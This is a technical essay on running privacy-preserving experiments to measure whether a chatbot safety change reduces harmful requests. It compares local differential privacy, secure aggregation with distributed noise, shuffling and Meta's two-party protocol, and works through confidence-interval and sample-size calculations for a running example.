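Companies that use local privacy tend to look for things that many people do. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple finds popular prompts for Genmoji, its feature for making custom emoji. Apple asks each device whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on it, and the device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple adds enough noise that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Hiding rare prompts is part of Apple's purpose, but a provider counting harmful requests needs to measure something rare.

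Apple also accepts weaker guarantees. Waudby-Smith and colleagues report that it has used $\varepsilon$ values of 2, 4 and 8 for tasks such as emoji suggestions. They found that at those values their own private intervals were nearly as narrow as a standard non-private one. But that standard interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, assumes only that each value lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't get narrower when the event is rare, so we can't infer much from the comparison about an outcome with a rate of 0.15%.

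### Testing for a difference

*Comparing Population Means under Local Differential Privacy*, by Ding, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2018), applies local privacy to ordinary product experiments. Each user's device holds a number, such as a count of how much they used an app. The device converts the number to a single bit, which is more likely to be 1 if the number is higher, then flips the bit with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. If the number can only be 0 or 1, this method is randomised response.

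A standard test for comparing the arms needs an estimate of each arm's mean and variance, but the noisy bits do not contain enough information about the variance. Suppose every user in one population has half the maximum count, while a second population is split evenly between users with zero and users with the maximum. The noisy bits from the two populations look the same. Ding and colleagues therefore had each device send a second noisy bit, based on the square of its count, and divided $\varepsilon$ between the two bits.

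They also tried a simpler method, running the test directly on the noisy bits. Equal true means in the two arms give equal expected shares of 1s, and a higher mean gives a higher expected share, so the analyst can test for a difference without reconstructing the original counts.

The simpler, direct test worked better when Ding and colleagues tried both on repeated samples from data on 20 million users, whose counts ranged from 0 to 15,000. When the two populations had equal means, the direct test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. The version that estimated variances did so much more often, even with large samples and a total $\varepsilon$ of 5. A provider counting users who make harmful requests would avoid this problem, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can be calculated from its rate.

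To detect a real difference between two countries with 80% power, the direct test also needed roughly three times as many users at $\varepsilon = 5$ as a test without privacy. The paper calls this "totally acceptable", partly because more people might share their data if they didn't have to trust the company. But $\varepsilon = 5$ would give little protection to a user already suspected of making harmful requests.

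Ding and colleagues also let some users send exact values while the others sent noisy ones. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the test needed about half as many users when half of them sent exact values. This approach would be hard to use for harmful requests, because the users willing to send exact values would probably be those with nothing to hide. The exact values would then show how the safety change affected the users the provider was least worried about.

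### What has to stay hidden

An experiment records each user's outcome and arm. The more of this information the noise has to hide, the less accurate the result. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) distinguishes earlier methods that hide only the outcome from those that also hide which group a person belongs to. Its own method, developed at LinkedIn, hides only the group, for attributes such as race or gender.

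In the chatbot experiment, only the outcome needs to be kept private. The provider assigned the arms at random, so a user's arm reveals nothing about the user, and the provider has to know it to serve the right version of the chatbot. The device can therefore use all of $\varepsilon$ to hide the outcome.

Randomising the arm as well as the outcome would make the estimate much less precise. Suppose each device in the running example randomised the two separately, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each. The outcome would be noisier, and each reported arm would mix treated and untreated users, shrinking the visible difference between arms to about a quarter of its true size. After correction for both effects, the margin would grow from 0.27 percentage points to about 2.2.

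Ohnishi and Awan (2023) found a similar penalty when they compared three designs in *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments*. In the first, each person adds noise to their outcome and their arm separately. In the second, each person combines the two into a single number and adds noise to that. With equal arms, the number is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, so the average over everyone is an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. In the third, which is for analysts who don't know the probability of being assigned to treatment, each person sends three noisy numbers.

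They simulated experiments with 10,000 people and outcomes between 0 and 1. The table gives the average full width of the 95% confidence interval at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1.

| What each person sends | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Outcome and arm, with separate noise | 0.915 |
| One combined number | 0.117 |
| Three numbers, assignment probability unknown | 0.553 |

All three designs produced intervals that contained the true effect about 95% of the time, so the wide intervals reflected real uncertainty. The combined number doesn't give quite the same protection as separate noise, though. Its noise is large enough to hide a change in the outcome if the arm stays the same. If both could change, the combined number could move twice as far, and the guarantee would weaken to $\varepsilon = 2$. Doubling the noise would restore the guarantee but widen the interval to about 0.22, which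 is still much narrower than 0.915.

Ohnishi and Awan also reanalysed a real experiment in Colombia, which randomly assigned 5,240 students to be eligible or ineligible for cash payments tied to school attendance. Without privacy protection, the estimated effect on attendance was 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to 5.4. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the interval was −11.8 to 13.1 points with the combined number and −89.8 to 55.9 points with separate noise.

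### Whether a better scheme exists

Flipping 0s as often as 1s minimises the error for a given privacy limit, even though nearly every user's true digit is 0. In *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016) examined schemes that treat the two digits differently. They proved that for any given $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 0$, the error is smallest when both digits are reported truthfully with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, however rare the trait is. Reporting either digit truthfully more often would reduce the error, but the privacy limit ties the two rates together, because the more often 0s are reported truthfully, the stronger the evidence a report of 1 gives that the user's true digit is 1.

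A lopsided scheme can beat the symmetric one if $\delta$ is above zero. In Holohan and colleagues' version, a device with a 0 always reports 0, and a device with a 1 reports 1 with probability $\delta$. Users who made no harmful request then add no noise, but any report of 1 proves that its sender made one. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a rate of 0.15%, this scheme beats the symmetric one only if $\delta$ is above about 0.0016, which is more than 3,000 times one divided by the number of users. At that threshold, it would expose two or three people in the control arm.

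More sophisticated statistics can't remove the noise either. Ohnishi and Awan tried Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions, and found that they did better than the standard methods when $\varepsilon$ was small. With 10,000 people and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they reduced the width of the interval for separate noise from 1.89 to 0.34, and the bias (the average error) from about 0.90 to 0.095. But an interval of 0.34 is 34 percentage points wide, far too wide to reveal a fall of 0.030 points. *Improving the Variance of Differentially Private Randomized Experiments through Clustering* (Javanmard, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2025) reduces the loss of precision by using known clusters of similar users. This might help a provider that already knew which kinds of users tended to make harmful requests, though the answer for most users would still be 0.

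Ohnishi and Awan also proved that, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, no locally private method can guarantee a mean squared error below a constant divided by $N\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of people in the experiment. Halving the typical error at the same $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many users. This limit applies whenever the provider receives each report separately and every report has to be private by itself.

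## What changes if the reports are added up before the provider sees them?

Local privacy needs so much noise because the provider sees every report separately. If the provider sees only the sum, a small amount of noise can protect everyone in it. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server learn the total of many users' numbers and nothing else about them. A TEE can also hide single reports, but its protection depends on the chip having no flaws.

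### Masks that cancel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are in the same arm of the experiment. Ana made a harmful request this week, so her app holds a 1, while Ben's and Chloe's each hold a 0. The apps count modulo 100, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, with 120 becoming 20 and −22 becoming 78.

Each pair of apps agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One app in the pair adds the mask to its digit and the other subtracts it. Ana and Ben share the mask 37, Ana and Chloe share 82, and Ben and Chloe share 15.

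| User | Digit | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | + 37 + 82 | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | − 37 + 15 | 78 |
| Chloe | 0 | − 82 − 15 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 101, which becomes 1 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the provider gets the correct total. The provider learns nothing else from the numbers 20, 78 and 3, because exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of three masks would produce them whether Ana, Ben or Chloe held the 1.

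The best-known protocol of this kind comes from Google. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a way to train a shared model on many phones without collecting their data. Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the server passes messages between them. Each phone keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Any two phones can then compute the same secret number, each using its own private key and the other's public key, and they use that number to generate their mask. The server sees only the public keys and can't work out the mask from them.

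A dishonest server could learn the masks by handing out false public keys. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones have no independent way to check each other's identity. They suggest having outsiders audit the small piece of code that exchanges the keys, or running it in a TEE. Someone who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing, even if the server has logged every message.

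### When a phone drops out

The masks don't cancel if a phone loses its connection or runs out of battery before sending its number. If this happens to Chloe's phone, the provider adds 20 and 78 and gets 98. To get the correct total of 1, it has to subtract 82 and 15, the masks Chloe shared with the others.

Ana's and Ben's phones have those masks, but in a large group some of the phones that could help may also have disconnected. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every phone split its secret key into shares at the start and give one share to each of the others. They use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any group above a set size can reconstruct the key, while a smaller group's shares reveal nothing about it. The remaining phones can then help the server remove a missing phone's masks.

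This repair creates a new weakness. Suppose Chloe's number, 3, arrives just after the server has declared her missing. The other phones have already helped the server reconstruct her masks, so it can add 82 and 15 to 3, get 100, and learn that her digit is 0. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that her number was late.

To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask that no other phone knows and splits that mask into shares as well. If Chloe's second mask is 50, her phone sends 53 instead of 3. The server then requests shares of a user's key from the other phones if that user is missing, or shares of their second mask if their number has arrived. An honest phone never reveals both for the same person, so a server that falsely reports Chloe missing is left with her digit plus 50 and cannot remove the 50.

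A server could still tell some phones that Chloe had dropped out and others that she hadn't, to try to collect both kinds of share. Requiring shares from more phones guards against this. If the server follows the protocol, just over half of the phones must contribute. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones.

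### Reaching a million users

In this protocol, every phone exchanges keys and shares with every other phone. That is acceptable for a few thousand phones that each send a large model update, but very inefficient for a million phones that each send one digit. Each user in the running example would transfer about 224 megabytes, according to Bonawitz and colleagues' formula for data transfer.

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, solved this problem by pairing each phone with only a few others. The number of partners grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so it rises very slowly. Their protocol can add up reports from a billion users with the same amount of data per user that the older protocol needed for a thousand, which would be roughly 0.2 megabytes for a one-digit report.

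Phones also had to wait for each other between rounds, which was inconvenient for an app that needs to report only once a week. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol in which each user sends a single message whenever it suits them. *DisAgg*, a newer proposal, has a small committee of users' devices add up the reports, because existing protocols often need many rounds or heavy cryptography, or handle dropouts poorly.

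A provider can avoid most of this coordination by involving a second organisation. Ana's app could split its 1 into two random-looking numbers, 64 and 37, which add up to 101, or 1 when only the last two digits are kept. It would send one number to the provider's server and the other to the second organisation's server. Each server would add up the numbers it received from all users, and the two subtotals, added in the same way, would give the true total. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies protocols of this type that hide individual reports as long as at least one server behaves honestly.

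The servers can also detect invalid reports. Without this check, one modified app could send 500 instead of 1 and erase the difference between the arms, and the masks would hide which app had sent it. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a companion standard for exchanging the messages, was still a draft in October 2026.

### Why the total still needs noise

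Secure aggregation hides everything except the total, but the total can still reveal information about individuals. If the provider learns that exactly one of Ana, Ben and Chloe made a harmful request, the probability it assigns to each of them having done so rises from 0.15% to 33%. If the total is three, the provider learns that all of them did.

Large groups are safer only if the provider can't compare totals for overlapping groups, as it could when one user's deletion changed the week's total. It could single out Chloe by comparing the total for all users with a total that excludes "users in Iceland who joined on 3 May", a filter that may match only her. By combining many overlapping totals, it can also work out the data of people whom no single comparison isolates. Cheu's *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model* cites a theoretical result that too many accurate answers let an attacker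 reconstruct individual records, and notes that researchers have carried out such attacks on published census statistics.

Adding noise solves this, as long as nobody knows exactly how much was added. If the provider added the noise, it could subtract it again, so in distributed differential privacy each device adds a small random number to its digit before masking it. The provider receives the sum of all the digits and random numbers, and cannot separate them.

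### Noise that protects only in the sum

Discussions of these methods often blur an important difference between local and distributed differential privacy. In both, each device randomises its own report, but local privacy protects every single report, while distributed privacy protects only the sum. If $M(x_i)$ is the report that user $i$'s device produces from the true digit $x_i$, distributed differential privacy requires that

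$$\Pr\Bigl[\sum_i M(x_i)\in S\Bigr]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr\Bigl[\sum_i M(x_i')\in S\Bigr]+\delta,$$

where the two sets of digits differ for one user.

Distributed privacy does little to protect a single report on its own. With local privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, about 269,000 of a million devices send the wrong digit. With distributed privacy, each device can draw a tiny share of the noise, and the shares add up to a whole-number version of Laplace noise in the total. On average, fewer than one device in the entire arm draws a share other than zero.

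If the provider sees only the total, one random number that could have come from any of a million devices is enough to protect them all. But anyone who saw Ana's report without its masks would be almost certain that she had made a harmful request. Users' privacy therefore depends on the secure aggregation working, whereas a locally private report protects its sender even if it leaks.

The devices also depend on each other to add noise. If a third of them drop out, a third of the noise is missing on average. The provider can prepare for this by having each device add 50% more variance, which reduces accuracy very little. Deliberate sabotage is harder to prevent. Surrounding one real person with invented users can work here, though it fails against Google's TEE system, where a single program adds all of the noise. If 999,999 invented devices add no noise, the provider can subtract their digits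 and read Ana's.

Google has used distributed differential privacy since at least 2023. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how the company used it to train the Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The paper claims protection only against an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A malicious server might get around this protection by inventing users or manipulating the exchange of keys.

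Even against an honest server, the formal guarantee was weak. Google set the noise low enough to keep the model useful, which put $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds. At $\varepsilon = 100$, a single result could in theory multiply an observer's odds by a number with 44 digits. The noise still helped in practice, as results on tests of how much the model had memorised from its training data improved more than twofold. The chatbot experiment can use a much smaller $\varepsilon$ because it needs only one count per arm, whereas a model update contains many numbers that all need noise.

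Shuffling lies between local and distributed privacy. Users send their reports to a service that puts them in random order and removes anything that identifies the sender, so the provider sees the separate reports but can't link them to people. In Cheu's example, each device sends its true digit and an extra digit that is usually 0 and occasionally 1. If the extra digit is 1 once in 10,000 times, a million devices add about 100 false 1s, give or take 10. The provider subtracts 100 from the total, and the remaining uncertainty is enough for $\varepsilon = 1$ with a $\delta$ far below one in a billion. Users must trust the shuffling service to keep the order secret, although Bell and colleagues showed how to build such a service from secure aggregation. If a few users drop out, the others lose only a little protection.

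### Estimating a treatment effect from hidden outcomes

Chen and colleagues were the first to design a randomised experiment that combines secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy. The server collects a separate sum for each arm and compares the arms' averages. If the server also had to be kept from learning which arm each user is in, every device could contribute to both sums, sending a dummy outcome of zero to the sum for the other arm. The chatbot provider doesn't need this, because it assigned the arms itself.

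The devices randomise their outcomes with the Poisson-binomial mechanism, which works like repeated coin flips. Each device sets the bias of an imaginary coin according to its outcome, flips the coin $m$ times and reports the number of heads. If the outcome $x_i$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, the probability of heads is

$$p_i=\frac12+\frac{\theta}{R}x_i,$$

where $\theta$ is a number up to 1/4 that sets how strongly the outcome affects the coin.

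For a yes-or-no outcome, $x_i$ can be 1 for a user who made a harmful request and −1 for anyone else. With $R = 1$ and $\theta = 1/4$, their coins come up heads 75% and 25% of the time. If each device flips four times, a harmful requester's device reports three heads on average and any other device reports one. The provider can expect the control arm in the running example to report

$$1{,}500\times3+998{,}500\times1=1{,}003{,}000 \text{ heads.}$$

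Subtracting the million heads it would expect if nobody had made a harmful request, and dividing by two, gives 1,500.

With four flips, chance shifts this estimate by about 430 users. More flips make the estimate more accurate but less private. At 25,000 flips per device, the typical error is about 5.5 users, and the total is private at $\varepsilon = 1$ with a $\delta$ of about one in a billion. But a single report would reveal whether its user had made harmful requests, because harmful requesters' devices would report about 18,750 heads and all others about 6,250, with a typical variation of only 68. Secure aggregation therefore has to hide the individual reports.

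Coin flips have an advantage over adding random numbers. Secure aggregation counts modulo some number, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did with 100. Most kinds of noise have no upper limit, so the total occasionally wraps around, which slightly biases the estimate. The number of heads can't exceed the number of flips, so the provider can choose a modulus that the total never reaches. In the example with 25,000 flips, each masked report would take about 35 bits, plus protocol overhead.

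Calculating the privacy loss exactly takes time roughly proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of flips, which is impractical for millions of users. Chen and colleagues found a faster method that overstates the loss by no more than 1%.

### The variance and the privacy budget

To compute a confidence interval, the provider needs to know how much outcomes vary between users. For an outcome such as minutes of use, the average isn't enough to calculate this. Chen and colleagues use the same solution that Ding and colleagues used under local privacy. Each device sends a second noisy report, based on the square of its outcome, and divides $\varepsilon$ between the two reports. The server calculates the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave 99% of $\varepsilon$ to the outcome and 1% to its square.

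This lopsided split makes sense because errors in the variance matter much less than errors in the averages. In a large experiment, most of the interval's width comes from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of users. Noise in the averages adds a part that shrinks as $1/n$. Noise in the squares affects only a part that shrinks as $1/n^{1.5}$, so it quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

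With a yes-or-no outcome, the second report is unnecessary. Each digit is 0 or 1, so $x^2 = x$ and the sum of the squares equals the count. An arm with harmful-request rate $p$ has a variance of $p-p^2=p(1-p)$, which the provider can calculate from the noisy count without any further loss of privacy. Devices can then use the whole privacy budget for the count. The extra 1% of the budget makes little difference to accuracy, but omitting the second report simplifies the system. It also avoids the negative variance estimates that noise in the squares can cause, which Chen and colleagues had to replace with zero.

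### What the simulations found

Chen and colleagues tested the design on simulated people, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Outcomes could range from −1 to 1, and the true treatment effect was 0.2. The table gives the average full width of the 90% confidence interval at $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Simulated outcomes | People | No privacy | Central noise | Distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
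| Almost the same for everyone in an arm | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Much more varied | 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.137 | about 0.137 |
| Much more varied | 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.035 | about 0.036 |

According to the main text of the published paper, the experiment in the table's top row had 10,000 people, but the results fit 1,000. With 5,000 people per arm and the stated standard deviation of 0.05, the interval without privacy would be 0.0033 wide. The reported width is 0.0021, which fits 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 0.01. An appendix uses that smaller standard deviation, and its tables for 1,000 people show nearly the same widths.

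Hiding the individual outcomes from the analyst widens the interval only slightly, from 0.078 to 0.085. In the appendix's version of the experiment, the central interval is 0.084 wide, so there is almost no difference.

Differential privacy itself can widen the interval a lot, as it did in the simulation, from 0.002 to 0.085. But that simulation is an extreme case. The people in each arm were so alike that there was hardly any sampling error, while the noise still had to be large enough to hide someone whose outcome moved from −1 to 1. With more varied outcomes and 10,000 people, privacy noise widened the interval by only about 5%.

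### The running example with noisy totals

The chatbot experiment has far more users, and its sampling error is large compared with the noise that has to be added. By chance alone, the difference between the two arms' counts of harmful requesters typically varies by about 52 people (a variance of 2,696).

Laplace noise of scale 1 has a variance of 2. If the devices in each arm jointly produce this much noise, the total variance rises by 4, because independent errors add up as variances. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the harmful-request rate becomes

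$$0.030\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{2{,}696+2+2}}{1{,}000{,}000}\times100\approx0.030\pm0.0102\text{ percentage points.}$$

Without privacy noise, the margin is also 0.0102 to four decimal places. The noise widens it by about 0.07%, too little to affect any decision. The provider can be as confident that harmful requests fell as if it had counted them exactly. The privacy guarantee, $\varepsilon = 1$, is as strong as in the locally private experiment, which it made useless.

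The next table compares the methods for this experiment, all with $\varepsilon = 1$. Shuffling and the coin flips also need a small $\delta$.

| Method | Typical noise in each arm's count | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | none | 0.0102 |
| Distributed Laplace noise | 1.4 users | 0.0102 |
| Poisson-binomial mechanism, 25,000 flips | 5.5 users | 0.0103 |
| Shuffling with an extra digit | 10 users | 0.0105 |
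| Local randomised response | 960 users | 0.27 |

These figures assume that all the reports in each arm are added into a single sum. If the protocol could handle only 1,000 users at a time, each arm would need 1,000 sums, each with its own noise. The noise variance in each arm would rise from 2 to 2,000, and the interval would be 58% wider. Bell and colleagues' more efficient protocol therefore also makes the experiment more accurate.

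### Meta's protocol for two companies

Meta developed a different way to run private experiments for when two organisations each hold half of the data. Meta knows which people it randomly chose to see an advertisement, and the advertiser knows who bought something. They have to combine these records to find out whether the advertisement increased sales, but neither wants to give its own to the other. *Privacy-Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (Movahedi, Case and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-stage protocol for combining the records without either organisation handing them over.

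The companies first match their records by an identifier such as an email address, using encryption so that neither learns which of its people appear in the other's list. Someone with several email addresses may match records in both arms of the experiment. The protocol drops such people because they may have received both treatments.

In the second stage, the companies jointly compute the totals for each arm with secure multi-party computation, a family of techniques that includes secure aggregation. It can calculate almost anything from hidden data, not only sums, but is much slower than secure aggregation alone. The software Meta chose could process 2 million rows at once on the cloud machines Meta tested. Movahedi and colleagues scaled it to 500 million rows by dividing the data among many machines and masking each machine's partial result with a random number so that neither company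 could read the result.

The last stage adds noise. If one company generated all the noise, it could subtract that noise from the published result, so each adds its own noise to the version the other receives. A dishonest company could choose an enormous number as its noise and ruin the other's result. To prevent this, each company commits in advance to a list of random numbers, and the other secretly picks one for the protocol to use. Both companies then see the unused numbers and can check that they look like the agreed kind of noise.

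Movahedi and colleagues also compared ways of calculating a private confidence interval. Bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data, generally gave more robust results because effect sizes vary so widely across advertising experiments. It takes a lot of computation when every calculation has to run on hidden data, but an experiment that only counts harmful requesters can use the simple formula instead.

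The protocol has two acknowledged weaknesses. It assumes that both companies follow its rules, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. It also reveals exactly how many people appear on both lists, and because that number has no noise added, differential privacy does not cover it.

Meta turned the design into a product called Private Lift, which Meta's *Private Computation Solutions* describes as a way for advertisers to measure the causal effect of their ads. Reyes, a technical lead on the project, reported in 2022 that Private Lift was in beta, that its code was public and that more than 70 engineers and cryptographers were working on Meta's privacy technologies. At least one component of the code will now get only critical bug fixes, according to its Facebook download page.

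A chatbot provider usually has both the chats and the list of which users are in each arm of the experiment, so there is no second company to run the protocol with. The protocol would fit better where a business customer keeps its employees' chats on its own servers, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing allows. The customer could run the harm classifier, the provider could supply the list of arms, and both would learn only noisy totals from the protocol. This would protect employees' privacy from the provider but not from their employer, who would still have a list of everyone whose requests the classifier flagged.

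## How wide is the confidence interval, and how many users does the test need?

All the privacy methods described so far estimate the treatment effect by subtracting one noisy rate from another, so one formula gives the confidence interval for all of them. If the control and treatment arms have $n_c$ and $n_t$ users and noisy rates $\hat p_c$ and $\hat p_t$, the 95% interval for the fall is

$$(\hat p_c-\hat p_t)\pm1.96\sqrt{\underbrace{\frac{\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)}{n_c}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{n_t}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\frac{v_c}{n_c^2}+\frac{v_t}{n_t^2}}_{\text{privacy}}}.$$

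The sampling terms account for chance differences between the two random groups of users. In the privacy terms, $v_c$ and $v_t$ are the variances of the noise in each arm's count. Laplace noise added to an arm's total has $v=2/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the number of users. With local randomised response, every device adds noise, so $v=n\,e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$, which grows in proportion to $n$, the number of users in the arm.

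Adding users therefore helps much more with one noisy total per arm than with local privacy. With a noisy total, the privacy variance shrinks faster than the sampling variance, but with local privacy both shrink as $1/n$. In the running example at $\varepsilon=1$, the privacy variance under local privacy stays about 680 times as large as the sampling variance no matter how many users take part.

*Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2026) gives the same expression for a single group. Outside analysts can compute the interval only if the provider publishes the kind and amount of noise along with the counts.

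### Intervals that ignore the noise

If an analyst treats noisy counts as exact, the estimate is still right on average, but the confidence interval is too narrow because it leaves out the noise added for privacy. Karwa and Vadhan (2017), in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, warn that this can give "wildly incorrect results". They mention an earlier study of warfarin, a blood thinner, in which careless use of differential privacy would have led to unsafe doses.

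The harm from this omission depends on the method. With noisy totals at $\varepsilon=1$, the running example's interval would contain the true effect 94.98% of the time instead of 95%. With local privacy at the same $\varepsilon$, the analyst would report a margin of 0.010 percentage points for an estimate whose typical error is 0.136 percentage points, so the interval would contain the true effect only about 6% of the time.

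Schröder, Hartenstein and Feuerriegel (2025), in *PRIVATE*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true effect when they ignore the noise added for privacy. Their method estimates treatment effects from data in which people were not necessarily assigned at random, so it has to adjust for other differences between the groups. It also needs far more noise than a simple count does. They ran it 500 times on each of two artificial data sets at $\varepsilon=0.5$, using two kinds of statistical model. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect between 1% and 4% of the time when they ignored the noise, and about 95% to 96% of the time when they accounted for it.

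The same mistake can produce false alarms when analysts work with synthetic data, which are artificial records generated from noisy statistics. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) reports a test in which there was no effect to find and the intended false alarm rate was 5%. Treating the artificial records as real gave a "significant" result in 29% of cases at $\varepsilon=1$ and 49% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Generating more records didn't help, because they all contain the error in the statistics they came from.

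Noise can also put an interval in the wrong place. Friedberg and Rogers hid which of two groups each person belonged to by sometimes swapping the label, which mixes the groups and makes them look more alike. With equal groups and $\varepsilon=1$, a true difference of 25 percentage points appears as about 12. In simulations of 10,000 people in the appendix to *Privacy Aware Experimentation*, uncorrected intervals missed the true difference too often whenever it wasn't zero, while corrected intervals did not. Without the correction, collecting more data makes the interval miss more often, because it narrows around the wrong number.

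Assuming the wrong shape for the noise matters much less. The factor 1.96 assumes a normal distribution, and Laplace noise produces large errors more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. Even if Laplace noise were the only source of error in both arms, the formula's interval would contain the true value 94.1% of the time instead of 95%.

### The number of users

Before starting, the provider needs to know how many users will give it a good chance of detecting the effect. The usual target is 80% power. To reach it, the true effect $\Delta$ has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed for the interval to exclude zero, and the other 0.84 ensure that this happens in 80% of experiments rather than half. For two arms of $n$ users each, this means

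$$n\Delta^2=(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)+\frac{v_c+v_t}{n}\right].$$

The next table gives the solution for the running example, in which the harmful-request rate falls from 0.15% to 0.12%. The last column shows the highest probability an observer could assign to a particular user having made a harmful request, if the observer started from the general rate of 0.15%.

| Method | ε | Users needed in each arm | Highest probability the observer could reach |
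|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | none | 235,000 | no limit |
| Noisy totals | 1 | 237,000 | 0.41% |
| Noisy totals | 0.1 | 338,000 | 0.17% |
| Local privacy | 1 | 161 million | 0.41% |
| Local privacy | 2 | 32 million | 1.1% |
| Local privacy | 4 | 3.55 million | 7.6% |
| Local privacy | 8 | 294,000 | 82% |

Adding noise to the totals at $\varepsilon=1$ requires about 1,500 more users per arm. Even at $\varepsilon=0.1$, a very strong privacy guarantee, the experiment needs less than 50% more users than it would without noise.

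With local privacy, the test needs a practical number of users only when $\varepsilon$ is too large to protect the people who make harmful requests. At $\varepsilon=8$, about 335 of a million devices in the control arm would send a false 1, while nearly all the 1,500 harmful requesters' devices would send a true 1. Anyone who saw a report of 1 could be fairly confident that its sender had made a harmful request.

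The number of users needed depends as much on the size of the effect as on the privacy method. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. Without privacy noise, the provider would need about 31,000 users per arm to detect a safety change that halved the harmful-request rate, but 993,000 to detect one that cut it by a tenth.

Detecting a change in rarer harms also takes more users. If both rates were ten times lower, 0.015% and 0.012%, the experiment would need 2.35 million users per arm without noise and 2.37 million with noisy totals at $\varepsilon=1$. Local privacy at $\varepsilon=1$ would require 16 billion, more than the world's population. With noisy totals, the expected number of harmful requesters across both arms is about 640 at both the original and the lower rates.

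### When the noise matters for rare harms

Suppose the provider expects $m$ harmful requesters in an arm. When the harm is rare, the sampling variance of their count is close to $m$, and Laplace noise adds $2/\varepsilon^2$. If both arms have similar counts, the noise therefore widens the interval by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2m}}.$$

When $m$ falls to $2/\varepsilon^2$, the noise adds as much variance as sampling error does, and the interval is 41% wider than it would be without the noise. This threshold is two harmful requesters per arm at $\varepsilon=1$, eight at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and 200 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. With ten times as many harmful requesters as the threshold, the interval is only 5% wider.

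An experiment that expects only two harmful requesters per arm would be useless anyway. If the safety change did nothing, each harmful requester would be equally likely to be in either arm. Five of them would all land in the same arm by chance in 1 of 16 experiments (6.25%), which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. So with fewer than six harmful requesters in total, even an exact count could not show a significant fall, however well the safety change worked.

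Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, make the general argument that privacy noise does the most harm where the data were already too weak to support a conclusion. This is reassuring at $\varepsilon=1$ but not at much smaller values. Suppose an experiment at $\varepsilon=0.1$ has 200 harmful requesters in the control arm and 150 in the treatment arm. Without noise, the difference would be 50 with a margin of error of 37, enough to show that the rate fell. The noise raises the margin to 54, so the result is no longer significant.

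The rule applies to each total that gets its own noise, so splitting an arm into 1,000 batches makes the result less precise. Each control-arm batch would contain only 1.5 harmful requesters on average, below the threshold of two.

Sampling error also limits what the provider can learn from results broken down by country or type of harm. In a country with 10,000 users per arm, the provider would expect 15 harmful requesters in one arm and 12 in the other. Noise at $\varepsilon=1$ would widen the confidence interval by about 7%, but even without that noise the margin of error would be ten people, far more than the difference of three.

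### Stating the result as a percentage fall

A provider would probably rather announce that harmful requests fell by 20% than by 0.030 percentage points. The percentage depends on the relative risk, which is the treatment rate divided by the control rate, here 0.8. Dividing by a noisy number complicates the interval, so Shoham and Ligett work with the logarithm of the relative risk. If $X$ and $Y$ are the noisy counts in the treatment and control arms and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each, the variance of the logarithm is approximately

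$$\frac1X-\frac1{n_t}+\frac1Y-\frac1{n_c}+\sigma^2\left(\frac1{X^2}+\frac1{Y^2}\right).$$

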